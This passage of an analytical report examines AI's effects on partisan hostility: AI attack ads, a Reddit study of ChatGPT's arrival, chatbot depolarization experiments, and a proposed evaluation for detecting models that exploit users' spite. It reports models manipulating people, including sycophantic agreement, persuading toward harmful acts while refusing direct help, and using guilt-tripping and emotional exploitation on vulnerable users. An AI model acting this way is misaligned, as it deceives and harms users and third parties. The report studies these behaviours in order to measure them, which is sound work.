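Neither the Wesleyan counts nor the press reports measured whether AI ads changed votes. Ten days before the election, Dale Leal wrote that the ads' electoral and social impact was yet to be seen. Ridout, a specialist, predicted in comments to Rogelberg that false claims might influence voters even when they recognise an ad as AI-made, and that some people might stop believing anything.

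Election results alone can't answer the question. Campaigns spend the most where races are close, and an AI ad runs alongside hundreds of others. Comparing states that saw many AI ads with states that saw few would mostly compare competitive races with safe ones. A campaign could learn more by randomly choosing which towns see an AI ad and which see the same attack made with ordinary footage. This would also separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the attack. Research on negative campaigning suggests that the attack's effect would be close to zero on average.

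AI could worsen the usual backlash against attackers. In a poll of likely voters reported by Greenwood, 95 percent said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84 percent said the same of using an AI voice even for the campaign's own candidate. But voters have long told pollsters that they dislike negative ads, and campaigns keep running them. People may condemn deepfakes in general and still enjoy one about a politician they can't stand.

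### Operators who don't need votes

The Wesleyan counts cover paid ads on television, streaming services and digital platforms. They leave out ordinary posts, which are the main tool of foreign influence operations and accounts that make money from political outrage. These operators have different incentives from a campaign, which loses support if an attack offends more voters than it wins over. An account paid per view profits from furious viewers on either side, and a foreign operator who wants Americans to fight each other can pose as both a Democrat and a Republican.

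Anonymity protects people who run fake accounts from the backlash that a candidate risks by attacking an opponent. An operator who wanted to write as several different people, perhaps in a foreign language, once had to hire writers. A language model now does that work for very little money. But producing many posts doesn't guarantee an audience. To judge the harm, researchers need to know how many real people saw the posts and how they reacted, as well as how many posts the operator made.

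### Reddit after ChatGPT

Most people who use a chatbot to write about politics are not running a campaign. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* examined what happened to ordinary political argument when ChatGPT became available on 30 November 2022. The researchers collected 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before the launch with the three months after, then subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier:

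effect = (after − before, 2022–23) − (after − before, 2021–22)

The subtraction removes anything that happens every winter, such as a lull over Christmas.

The researchers measured political slant by scoring phrases according to which party's members of Congress used them more in 2021. "Gun violence" counts as liberal and "gas prices" as conservative. After the launch, comments by liberal-leaning users moved about 0.003 further left on a scale from −1 to 1, and comments by conservative-leaning users moved about 0.003 further right. Most comments score so close to zero that this was enough to move a typical comment from the middle of its own side to the most extreme 30 percent. But phrase counts reflect topics as well as opinions, so a conservative who started writing more about fuel and less about football would also appear to move right.

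Over the same period, comments became less toxic and less hostile, but anger did not noticeably change. The toxicity score came from a model trained on human ratings of online comments, and the hostility score from how closely a comment's words were related to the word "hate". Average toxicity fell by about 0.002 from a base of 0.173, and hostility by about 0.004 from a base of 0.504, each a drop of roughly 1 percent. The researchers say that the fall in toxicity would take a median comment to the most polite fifth, but so small a fall could do this only because nearly a third of comments have toxicity scores within 0.002 of each other.

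### Guessing which comments had help

The researchers couldn't see who had used ChatGPT, so they relied on four signs:

- longer comments
- more passive verbs
- text that an older language model, GPT-2, found easy to predict
- a low score from an OpenAI detector that estimates the chance that a human wrote a text

For some analyses, they labelled the 30 percent of comments with the lowest detector scores as AI-assisted.

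The detector's scores can't be taken literally. It gave the average comment only a 28.6 percent chance of being human, although three of the four three-month periods in the data came before ChatGPT's release. A cutoff at 30 percent will label 30 percent of comments as AI-assisted, however many really were. The researchers describe the labels as probabilistic, report similar results with cutoffs at 10 and 50 percent, and argue that random errors average out over millions of comments. But the errors may not be random. People who write long, smooth, predictable comments are more likely to be labelled AI-assisted, and they may also be more polite than others.

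Changes over time are more informative than the labels. After ChatGPT's launch, people who had rarely commented began writing longer and more predictable text, and the shift in predictability was five to ten times as large for them as for frequent commenters. They also accounted for most of the move toward the extremes. These changes fit the idea that they had started using ChatGPT.

### Polite agreement

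The researchers attribute the growing polarization to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the text they are given. Replies labelled as AI-assisted shifted from their author's usual position toward that of the post they answered, so replies to allies became more partisan and replies to opponents became more moderate.

Whether this polarizes a forum depends on whom people reply to. Suppose a liberal author normally writes at −0.2, and an AI-assisted reply moves halfway toward the post it answers. Liberal posts are at −0.4 and conservative posts at 0.4. If 80 percent of her replies go to liberals, the average post she answers is at −0.24, and her average moves to −0.22, away from the centre. If only 70 percent do, the average post is at −0.16, and she moves to −0.18, toward the centre. The researchers found that replies to allies had the stronger effect on r/politics.

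The study's civility measures would miss replies that encourage hostility by politely agreeing with it. Suppose someone posts that flooded towns in the other party's states deserved it, and a second user asks a chatbot to help write a reply. If the chatbot suggested "You raise a fair point about the consequences of how people vote," the reply would score as perfectly civil.

Hostility also fell in replies to people on the same side. Among conservative authors, it fell by 0.0058 in replies to fellow conservatives and by 0.0055 in replies to liberals. If dislike of the other party had declined, replies to opponents should have improved more. The forum seems to have become slightly more polite in general, which is a weaker result than a decline in affective polarization.

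### What else changed that winter

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of other changes at about the same time, most obviously the midterm election on 8 November 2022. The national campaign ended in the months before the launch, and the comparison year had no midterms. People may have calmed down because the election was over.

The researchers tested this by pretending that ChatGPT had come out at other times, including three weeks earlier, almost exactly the date of the election. They found no sign of polarization starting then. This supports the result on slant, but the checks they describe don't address civility, for which the end of a campaign is a more natural explanation.

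The pattern across users also fits poorly with the idea that ChatGPT made the forum more civil. The decline in toxicity was clearest among frequent commenters, who showed the fewest signs of using AI. Among occasional commenters, who showed the most, it was too small to distinguish from zero. Comments that the detector classified as human also became more civil. The researchers suggest that polite AI-assisted comments changed the tone of the forum and that others adapted. That could be true, but the data would look the same if the forum had calmed down for unrelated reasons. The typical frequent commenter also began posting about 50 percent more per month than the year before, which suggests that something other than writing style had changed.

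The study covers only ChatGPT's first three months, when its users were early adopters and the models were far weaker than today's. A better test would compare similar forums that gained access to a chatbot at different times.

### Deliberate use and default behaviour

The ads and the Reddit comments differ in who chose the tone. Paxton's campaign decided to mock Talarico and then used AI to do it. A Reddit user who asks for help with a comment often leaves the tone to the chatbot, which its makers trained to be polite. Both findings can be true because a polite default does little to stop someone who asks for an attack.

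The evidence of deliberate use is much firmer, since anyone can watch the ads. But it doesn't show how much hostility AI added. Party committees were running mostly negative ads twenty years ago, long before they could generate a fake version of an opponent. AI has probably made attacks cheaper and more vivid without making campaigns more eager to attack. Blakeman's 22 ads suggest AI also lets campaigns produce more attacks, although some of those ads may have replaced attacks his campaign would have made anyway.

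The evidence that chatbots make text more civil by default is weak, and the effect is tiny if it exists. It does fit what is known about how companies train chatbots, which makes it more plausible than the Reddit data alone would. It would matter most in text that people don't bother to make hostile. Fundraising emails could become milder or angrier, because a consultant who asks a chatbot for a draft will probably get something milder than a human colleague would write, but can then ask for an angrier version.

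## Can AI lower partisan hostility as easily as it could raise it?

Talking with a chatbot for a few minutes can make American partisans up to 12 points warmer toward the other side on a 100-point scale, but most of the gain disappears within weeks. Researchers have rarely used a chatbot to make people colder toward the other side, so nobody knows whether lowering hostility is easier than raising it.

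If a chatbot can create goodwill toward the other party as easily as hostility, then hostility is just one of many feelings that a conversation can shift for a while. If a chatbot can increase hostility more than goodwill, or if the hostility lasts longer, anyone who wants to influence people has a reason to prefer it.

### An opponent who agrees

When a Democrat and a Republican talk politics, they usually disagree. If the conversation changes the Democrat's feelings, a researcher can't tell whether the Republican's party or opinions caused the change. A chatbot can be assigned any combination of party and opinion. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to separate the two in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. In September 2025, they had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each pick an issue and write down their opinion. The chatbot then presented itself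 as a supporter of the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant's opinion, for up to four exchanges.

People in the comparison group talked with a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, which is how most political conversations go. The table shows how the other groups' feeling-thermometer ratings differed from that group's.

| Chatbot | Warmth toward own party | Warmth toward other party | Gap between the two |
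|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −2.3 | about +0.8 | −3.1 |
| Other party, agreed | −1.0 | +4.3 | −5.3 |
| Other party, disagreed | about −0.7 | +2.3 | −3.0 |

(Each approximate figure follows from the other two in its row.)

A fellow partisan who disagreed narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties mainly by making them think less of their own party, while an opponent who agreed did so mainly by making them like the other party more. Only the second change is a fall in hostility. In the model with separate weights for the two parties, someone who cools toward her own party has a smaller in-party weight but may be just as willing as before to see the other party harmed.

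A chatbot opponent that disagreed with participants also narrowed the gap, although partisans expect opponents to disagree. That effect disappeared when the researchers looked only at participants who had correctly recognised the chatbot's position, and they suspect the chatbot's civil tone was partly responsible.

These figures are differences between one political chat and another, so some of the 5.3 points may come from the agreeable co-partisan making people more polarized rather than from the opponent making them less so. The differences in warmth had disappeared when 1,627 participants answered a follow-up survey at least four weeks later.

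### A typical opponent

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 3,960 American partisans. The researchers told the chatbots to answer as a typical member of the other party, but didn't script their opinions.

In one study, 500 Democrats and Republicans spent ten minutes asking such a chatbot about environmental policy, and their warmth toward the other party rose by 4.3 points. Everyone had the same kind of conversation, so the rise might have come simply from enjoying the chat. To check this, the researchers gave 679 Democrats ten minutes with a "Republican" chatbot, a chatbot that debated cats and dogs, or the arcade game Space Invaders. Those who talked to the "Republican" rated Republicans at 29 on average, while the other two groups rated them at 17.

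A five-minute version with 1,104 Democrats raised warmth by 9.8 points compared with the cats-and-dogs chat. A week later the difference was 1.0 point, too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers combined the week-later ratings from both experiments, they found a small effect of 0.12 standard deviations, mostly among the more extreme half of participants.

The chatbots may have worked by correcting mistakes. Democrats greatly underestimated how much Republicans care about buying environmentally friendly products. On a scale from 1 to 5, Republicans averaged 3.7 and the "Republican" chatbot averaged 3.1, which was too low but still closer than Democrats' own guesses. People whose guesses improved most also warmed most. A language model rated the conversations, and its ratings showed that the opposing chatbots differed from the cats-and-dogs one more in contradicting stereotypes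 than in friendliness. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because a chatbot that debates pets has no reason to contradict stereotypes about Republicans.

Correcting mistaken beliefs might reduce spite too, since partisans in the nastiness game overestimated their opponents' ill will. However, these chatbots corrected beliefs about green shopping, which are very different from beliefs about opponents' malice.

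The researchers also measured behaviour. They had 1,069 partisans chat for five minutes, either with an opposing chatbot about immigration or with the other chatbot about pets. Participants then chose between a three-minute conversation with a real member of the other party and three minutes of thinking about their own death. Of those who had talked to the opposing chatbot, 67 percent chose the conversation, compared with 61 percent of those who had talked about pets. They had to go through with their choice, so few can have picked the conversation just to please the researchers. However, some may have picked it because they wanted an argument.

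### When arguing with an AI does not help

Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, had less success. They asked 527 Americans to argue with a chatbot or write an essay alone. Some defended their own opinion and others played devil's advocate. The researchers predicted that arguing with a chatbot would narrow the gap between people's views of allies and opponents more than writing alone would, but overall it did not.

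The researchers also expected people who played devil's advocate to soften most, because people can persuade themselves with arguments they have to invent. But among those who argued with the chatbot, people who defended their own opinion softened 0.21 standard deviations more than devil's advocates did. The chatbot always took the opposite side, so it argued eloquently for what the devil's advocates really believed, which may have discouraged them from reconsidering it.

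Among people who defended their own opinion, arguing with the chatbot beat writing an essay by 0.33 standard deviations. But only 58 people wrote essays of either kind, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. By the start of a second session two weeks later, the gap had widened again, although people were then asked about opponents on a different issue.

Opinions can also soften while feelings toward people who disagree stay the same. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested a chatbot that tried to move people toward the middle on American aid to Ukraine. The control group talked to a chatbot that tried to make them feel validated and more confident in their existing opinion. Among the 811 participants, those who talked to the moderating chatbot ended up about 0.4 points closer to the middle of a seven-point scale than the control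 group, and a significant difference remained a month later. But they felt no warmer than the control group toward people with very different opinions.

In a second trial, on immigration, participants could give part of a dollar to someone on the opposite side. They gave 20 to 25 cents on average, whether they had talked to an AI, talked to a human or read a page of arguments. The trial had no untreated control group, so all three experiences could have made people equally more generous. The game also can't distinguish spite from indifference, because spiteful and indifferent people would both keep the whole dollar.

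### The same argument from a machine

People may also react differently to an opposing argument if they believe a machine wrote it. In *Receptive to AI*, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) gave 665 people a message against their own view on gun control, telling some that an AI model wrote it and others that it came from an advocacy group. The wording was the same under both labels, but people rated the other side more warmly when they thought the message came from AI (40.5 on average, compared with 36.0). The study compared only these two labels, so the advocacy group label may have made people colder without the AI label making anyone warmer.

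In related experiments, people considered AI sources less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them than human ones. That trust could help any message, good or bad. In Walsh (2025), *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala warns that this trust could help misinformation spread. The same article describes research by Robb Willer, also at Stanford, in which people read AI-written arguments without knowing who had written them. The arguments had the strongest effect on people who already agreed with them, so Willer thinks such messages could increase polarization.

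### How large are the effects?

Three of these studies report warmth toward the other side in points on the same 0-to-100 scale.

| Study | Comparison | Right afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Opponent who agreed, against co-partisan who agreed | +4.3 | No detectable difference after a month |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | After ten minutes with a typical opponent, against before | +4.3 | Not measured |
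| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Ten minutes with a typical opponent, against cats and dogs (Democrats only) | +12.2 | Slight difference after a week |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Five minutes with a typical opponent, against cats and dogs (Democrats only) | +9.8 | +1.0 after a week |
| Lu and colleagues | Message labelled as AI, against advocacy group | +4.5 | Not measured |

Standardized effects can mislead here. Lira Luttges and colleagues report the rise of 4.3 points as 0.37 standard deviations and the rise of 9.8 as 0.46, which makes the two look similar. They seem to have divided the smaller rise by the standard deviation of individuals' changes and the larger one by the standard deviation of people's ratings, which is larger. Ratings in their samples had a standard deviation of about 20 points, and dividing everything in the "right afterwards" column by 20 gives effects from about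 0.2 to 0.6.

The biggest gains came from samples that included only Democrats. In the ten-minute experiment, the control groups rated Republicans at just 17, which left plenty of room for ratings to rise.

### The missing half of the comparison

Ethics boards rarely permit experiments meant to make people more hostile, because a successful one would leave participants worse off. Walter defended the depolarization trials partly by arguing that they aimed for moderation, and a researcher trying to stir up hatred couldn't make that argument.

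A few studies have raised hostility mildly, including the feed experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, which moved warmth by about two degrees in each direction. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) came closest to testing both directions with chatbots. In two experiments with 1,035 Americans in early 2025, chatbots argued against each participant's most strongly held political view. A blunt version argued firmly and avoided any sign of openness, while a listening version acknowledged the participant's points and asked questions. A control group chatted about firefighters.

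The listening version made people warmer toward those who disagreed with them, by 0.23 standard deviations compared with the control chat and 0.55 compared with the blunt version. The effect of bluntness follows by subtraction:

blunt − control = 0.23 − 0.55 = −0.32

On the thermometer, the blunt version lowered people's warmth toward opponents slightly more than the listening version raised it. Participants also rated how selfish, mean or intelligent such opponents were. These ratings were 0.31 more favorable after the listening version than after either the blunt version or the control chat about firefighters, so bluntness itself barely changed them. The blunt and listening versions changed opinions on the issue by nearly the same amount.

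*Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* also found, in an experiment with 3,231 people in Britain and the United States, that respectful counterarguments made people more open to other views than disrespectful ones did. Evidence worked better than emotion, and the party of the person arguing made no significant difference.

These results don't show how far a chatbot designed to raise hostility could push people. Researchers make chatbots meant to reduce hostility as effective as possible, but Hruschka and Appel's blunt version only argued firmly and had no instructions to malign anyone. Propagandists don't need an ethics board's approval, so they could go much further.

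The blunt chatbot also turned people against the side it was arguing for. Someone who runs fake accounts might exploit this by posing as an obnoxious opponent. A more familiar worry is that a chatbot on the user's own side will encourage contempt for the other side, but the evidence on that is even thinner. The agreeable co-partisan in Kim and colleagues' experiment may have made people more polarized, but Walter's validating chatbot left its users no colder toward opponents than the moderating one did.

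### Who agrees to talk

Most of these participants were answering surveys for money, and many would never have chosen such a conversation. Lira Luttges and colleagues measured this reluctance in an experiment with 608 partisans. On average, people were willing to spend 9.7 minutes contemplating their own death to avoid a three-minute conversation about immigration with a human opponent, and 5.1 minutes to avoid one with an AI opponent.

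Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment were happiest with the chatbot that shared both their party and their opinion. They were less satisfied with the chatbot from the other party that agreed with them, even though it did the most to improve their feelings toward that party. Labelling a source as AI may not attract people either. Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, tested how 2,011 Americans chose between news sources. People rated AI-attributed news as negatively as news from the other side, and strongly preferred sources that shared their politics.

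People who volunteer may also differ from those who don't. Fewer than 10 percent of the eligible people on the recruitment site completed Zhu and colleagues' survey, and 34 percent of participants did not finish the second session. Women and Republicans were more likely to drop out. The researchers had described the task as collecting data for AI training, and some people may never have seen it, so the low response doesn't prove that people were avoiding politics.

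It may be harder or easier to reduce hostility in someone who seeks out hostile content than in a survey volunteer. In Lira Luttges and colleagues' experiments, the small effect that lasted a week was strongest among the more extreme partisans, so these chats don't work only on moderates. But those partisans had agreed to take part in a paid survey, so they may differ from people who seek out hostile content.

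Reach can matter more than the size of the effect. Suppose one partisan in twenty accepts a chat that warms their feelings toward the other party by 10 points. The average partisan becomes half a point warmer. A feed that cools everyone by one point would have twice as much effect in the other direction, without having to persuade anyone to talk to an opponent.

### Lowering hostility is influence too

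A chatbot that makes people like each other more can also change their political views. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues tested an AI-led conversation about immigration with 1,108 American adults. It reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations and increased support for pro-immigration policies. Someone who wants tighter borders could fairly call that campaigning. Walter's moderating chatbot also aimed at a particular policy, keeping aid to Ukraine at its current level.

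Some of these methods also come close to manipulation. The chatbots that played typical opponents left people with more accurate beliefs about the other party, but Kim and colleagues' chatbot took whatever position the experiment required. After a chatbot playing a member of the other party agreed with them, participants placed that party about 11 points closer to their own position on a 100-point scale than the comparison group did. If most Republicans disagree with a Democrat about tariffs, a chatbot that plays a Republican who agrees with her may leave her with warmer feelings toward Republicans but a less accurate picture of their views.

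Hostility can also be justified. Hruschka and Appel argue that depolarization isn't a worthwhile goal when one side's position is racist or otherwise opposed to a democratic constitution, because a chatbot might persuade people to see value in the views of those who oppress a minority. Similarly, a chatbot might help the corrupt county commissioner keep his seat if it calmed the resident's anger at him by emphasizing what she has in common with his party.

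## How could an evaluation detect that a model exploits spite?

An evaluation would have to show that the model uses hostility as a tactic more often when it learns that a user resents the other party, and that the prospect of hurting that party persuades people more than an ordinary appeal does. Existing tests measure whether models will persuade people, which manipulative tactics they use and whether they lean left or right, but none of those described below covers both effects.

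### What existing tests measure

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models try to persuade. One model argued for a claim, and another played a user who initially disbelieved it. The 600 claims ranged from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and calls for violence. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user in 59 of 100 conversations about plainly harmful acts, yet it refused every time the researchers asked for direct help with such acts. A model that won't help someone hurt a group may therefore still try to talk people into it. But the evaluation scores only whether the model tried, so a model that defended a tax cut with budget figures would score the same as one that promised the cut would ruin the other party's voters.

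*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents PersuSafety, a test in which a judge model scored simulated conversations for 15 unethical tactics, from guilt-tripping to deception. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the unethical tasks but used unethical tactics heavily in the ones it accepted, so a refusal rate can be a poor guide to what a model does once it accepts a task. The simulated users had traits such as anxiety and gullibility, but none had a profile built around political hostility.

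*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to test for six "dark patterns", such as favouring the developer's own products or fostering a false friendship with the user. None of the six concerns hostility to political groups. The closest is sycophancy, which includes reinforcing a user's echo chamber. Sycophancy was the rarest of the six, appearing in 13 percent of conversations.

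Developers have come closer to detecting this in their tests of political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions that run from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A grading model looks for five kinds of bias, including "user escalation", language that mirrors and amplifies the political stance in the question. Escalation was among the three most common kinds when bias appeared, mostly in answers to the angry versions. This measure should register an answer that meets a user's contempt for the other party with more contempt, but it would also register one that amplified a view on taxes without disparaging anyone. Because the model has no goal of its own in these tests, they can show that it goes along with a user's anger but not that it uses the anger to get something.

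OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. The estimate covers all responses, including recipes and computer code. If only one response in 200 were about politics, the rate among political responses could be as high as 2 percent.

Anthropic's main political test compares a model's answers to paired prompts, one leaning left and the other right. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test rewards equal treatment, so a model that maligned both parties equally could do well. Anthropic also uses 600 election prompts. Half are harmful requests, such as writing misinformation, and half are legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material. A truthful campaign email that invited readers to enjoy their opponents' losses would be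 hard to classify as either. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the company acknowledged that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

DeepMind's count of othering and maligning is the most direct measure of hostility in any of these tests. But Akbulut and colleagues studied only models that talk directly to their target. They left out models that write manipulative material for other people to distribute, which is how a campaign would normally use a model.

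### What European law treats as manipulation

A developer could also take its definition of manipulation from the law. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". They say the Act's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

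This makes the law awkward to test against, because researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to find out whether a model would. Akbulut and colleagues instead measured small losses, such as a participant giving away part of a bonus, and argued that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. That argument fits spite well, because a petition to cut a town's funding might succeed with fifty thousand signatures even though each signature does almost nothing by itself.

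Most victims of spite never spoke to the model, so an evaluation that recorded only what happened to the user would miss the out-party's losses. A 2023 draft of the EU AI Act, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote, covered significant harm to "another person or group of persons" as well as to the person manipulated.

The same draft required that the technique appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. A truthful appeal to a motive that the voter endorses might not do so. To check, researchers could contact participants a week later, remind them of the reason the message gave, and ask whether they still stand by what they did. If people who responded to an appeal to harm were more likely than others to say no, that would suggest the appeal had worked against their own judgement.

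### A proposed experiment with matched appeals

The proposed design below would test whether a promise to harm the out-party moves people more than a promise to benefit their own side, when the rest of the message is the same.

Suppose the request is to sign a petition for a new formula that divides road-repair money among counties. The formula would give slightly more to counties that support the participant's party and slightly less to counties that support the other. Democrats and Republicans would see mirror-image formulas, so that each could sign for one that favours their own side. The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of four groups:

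- **Benefit:** the message gives the gain to the participant's own side as the reason to sign.
- **Harm:** the message gives the loss to the other side as the reason to sign.
- **Facts:** the message explains how the formula works and what it costs, without a partisan reason.
- **Control:** the participant reads about an unrelated subject and then sees the petition.

The first three groups would all read the same paragraph about which counties gain and lose, and by how much. Otherwise the harm message might get more signatures only because people learned of the loss from it. In the model with a weight β on the other side's welfare, the shared paragraph keeps the expected harm h roughly equal across the three groups. One message might still make the loss seem larger, so the researchers should also ask participants to estimate it.

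The messages that appeal to spite and those that appeal to loyalty need to be equally long and equally intense. The model under test could write the drafts, and a separate panel with members from both parties could rate how strongly each one makes them feel, so that researchers keep only pairs with similar ratings. But if spite persuades people partly because it is more exciting than loyalty, matching the intensity removes that part of its effect. A second comparison, in which the model writes each appeal without limits on length or intensity, would include it. Both comparisons need dozens of petitions on different subjects, since a result from one pair of messages might depend on a single phrase.

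Participants would rate their support for the formula from 0 to 100 before and after reading, then decide whether to sign. Each would also have a $1 bonus and could pay to take 30 cents from an anonymous supporter of the other party, with nobody receiving the money. The price would be 0, 3, 10 or 30 cents, chosen at random. If only β mattered, participants would pay these prices only if their β were below 0, −0.1, −1/3 and −1, respectively. Some participants would instead be able to take the money from a stranger whose politics they didn't know, which would show how much of the harm comes from careless clicking or general nastiness.

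The main result is the effect of the harm appeal minus the effect of the benefit appeal. If H, B and C are the signing rates in the harm, benefit and control groups, then

(H − C) − (B − C) = H − B

Suppose 25 percent of the control group, 30 percent of the benefit group and 34 percent of the harm group sign. The harm appeal gained 9 points over no appeal, but only 4 of them come from offering harm instead of benefit. Reporting only the 9 points would overstate the effect of spite, because any partisan argument could have gained the other 5.

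Signing and paying to hurt can move separately, and each combination has a different meaning.

| Signing (harm compared with benefit) | Paying to hurt (harm compared with benefit) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More | More | The appeal increased ill will, and ill will probably helped win signatures |
| More | Same | The appeal used ill will that people already had, or signing felt like loyalty |
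| Same | More | The appeal made people more spiteful but won no extra signatures |
| Same | Same | No sign that offering harm has any special power |

To interpret the second row, researchers would need to know how participants felt beforehand. In a separate survey a week earlier, they could offer participants the chance to take a stranger's money. If the extra signatures came mainly from people who had taken an opponent's money, existing spite would explain the result better than loyalty. The third row would still be worrying, even though the appeal failed to persuade.

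### How many participants it needs

The number of people needed in each group depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two signing rates. The 1.96 means that chance alone would produce a significant result only 5 percent of the time, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For signing rates of 30 and 34 percent,

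n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2244) / 0.0016 ≈ 2,130

Four groups of that size come to about 8,500 people. Detecting a difference of 2 points instead of 4 would take about 8,400 people in each group.

DeepMind's policy experiments suggest that the difference could easily be this small. A whole conversation with the model raised petition signing by only about 5 percentage points compared with a set of cards, and two matched messages would probably differ by less. An evaluation with groups the size of DeepMind's, about 1,200 people each, can reliably detect only differences of at least 5 or 6 points.

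Spite is also harder to detect in an average if only some people feel it. Suppose 30 percent of partisans feel ill will toward the other side, and among them the harm appeal wins 10 more points than the benefit appeal, while the two appeals do equally well with everyone else. The overall difference is only 3 points, and detecting it takes about 3,800 people per group. If the researchers used the earlier survey to recruit only the hostile 30 percent, they would need about 350 per group.

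However, a study of hostile partisans alone would miss any backlash among the others. If the harm appeal did 5 points worse than the benefit appeal with the remaining 70 percent, it would lose 3.5 points overall from that group and gain only 3 from hostile partisans. A campaign that used it on everyone would then do half a point worse than one that used the benefit appeal. The best compromise is to recruit extra hostile partisans, keep a sizeable sample of the rest, and weight the results to match the population.

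### Changing one detail in a user's profile

The matched messages test whether spite works. A separate test has to show whether the model reaches for it unprompted.

An evaluation could follow Liu and colleagues, who gave models the same task with the user's vulnerabilities either visible or hidden. Even when the goal was ethically neutral, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 2 when the vulnerabilities were visible, and its score for guilt-tripping rose from 0.70 to 1.28. But revealing the vulnerabilities also gives the model more information, and the model may treat the extra detail as a hint about what the researchers want.

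A fairer test would swap one detail about the user for another of the same length. The model gets a goal, such as persuading the user to sign the road-repair petition, and a profile that lists the user's job, town, hobbies and party. Depending on the version, one more line says that the user enjoys the other party's defeats, is proud of their own party, or is fond of gardening. The researchers give no instructions about tactics. They count the conversations in which the model maligns the other party's supporters and, separately, those in which it presents harm to those supporters as a reason to sign.

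If the model maligned opponents in 10 percent of conversations with proud partisans and 15 percent with hostile ones, about 680 conversations per version would be enough to detect the difference. Half of the profiles should describe Democrats and half Republicans, which would also show whether the model is more likely to malign one party than the other.

Some of the difference may arise because the model agrees with whatever users say. Such a model will malign the opposing party more when the user is hostile to that party, whether or not it is trying to get anything from the user. To separate agreement from exploitation, the researchers would repeat the test without giving the model a goal. Suppose the detail showing the user's hostility raises the rate of maligning from 10 to 15 percent when the model is trying to get a signature, and from 2 to 6 percent when it is only chatting. The goal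 would then account for 1 of the 5 points, and agreement for the other 4. That agreement could still do harm, but a developer would need a different remedy for it.

The same swap works for a model that writes on someone else's behalf. Researchers could ask for a fundraising email and describe the recipients as hostile to the other party, proud of their own, or keen on gardening. This version matters most for campaigns, and no participants have to read the emails.

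### Watching for drift during training

A model that passes these tests may fail them after its developer trains it on audience reactions. To check for this, the developer could save a copy after each round of training and run the profile test on every copy, keeping the test prompts out of the training data.

The developer should put another copy through the same training with the audience's choices shuffled at random, because training can change a model's style even when the feedback carries no information. If only the copy with real feedback became more hostile, the audience's preferences would be the likely cause. Training runs also differ by chance, so the developer should compare several pairs of copies, using both mixed audiences and audiences drawn from a single party.

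A gradual rise in partisan attacks is hard to detect early. Suppose 2 percent of a model's messages attack the other party, an attack beats a civil message 60 percent of the time, and each new copy of the model perfectly imitates the winning messages. The share of attacks rises to only 2.4 percent after one round but reaches about 11 percent after ten. Detecting the rise after one round would take about 22,000 messages each from the original model and the new copy, compared with only about 110 each after ten rounds.

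A developer can use the matched messages before training to predict its likely effect. If the intended audience chooses the harm message over the benefit message more than half the time, training on that audience's choices will probably make harm messages more common. This prediction could be wrong, because real training compares messages that differ in many other ways.

### Can a judge tell criticism from maligning?

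All of these counts depend on a judge, usually another language model. The judge has to distinguish criticism, such as "the governor cancelled the inspections", from a claim that everyone who voted for the governor is corrupt. DeepMind's judge did well on clear examples but poorly on hard ones.

Even a good judge can mislead when the behaviour is rare. If r is the true share of replies that malign, s the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of innocent replies that it flags by mistake, then the share it reports is

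s × r + f × (1 − r)

If 2 percent of a model's replies exploit spite, and the judge flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest, it reports a rate of 6.7 percent, and nearly three quarters of the replies it flags are false positives. These errors matter less when researchers compare two versions of a user profile, as long as the judge makes them equally often for both. But a hostile user's insults might confuse the judge and raise its false positive rate from 5 to 10 percent in those conversations. The reported rate would then rise from 6.7 to 11.6 percent even though the model had behaved identically. Hiding the user's messages and profile from the judge would prevent this, but the judge would then need a list of relevant facts to decide whether an accusation in a reply was fair.

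The judge should also answer yes or no instead of rating hostility on a long scale. Kowal and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human labels 84 percent of the time on whether a message was an attempt to persuade. When they had models persuade at 100 different strengths, the judge's ratings were barely better than guessing, and it chose some values, such as 85, far too often.

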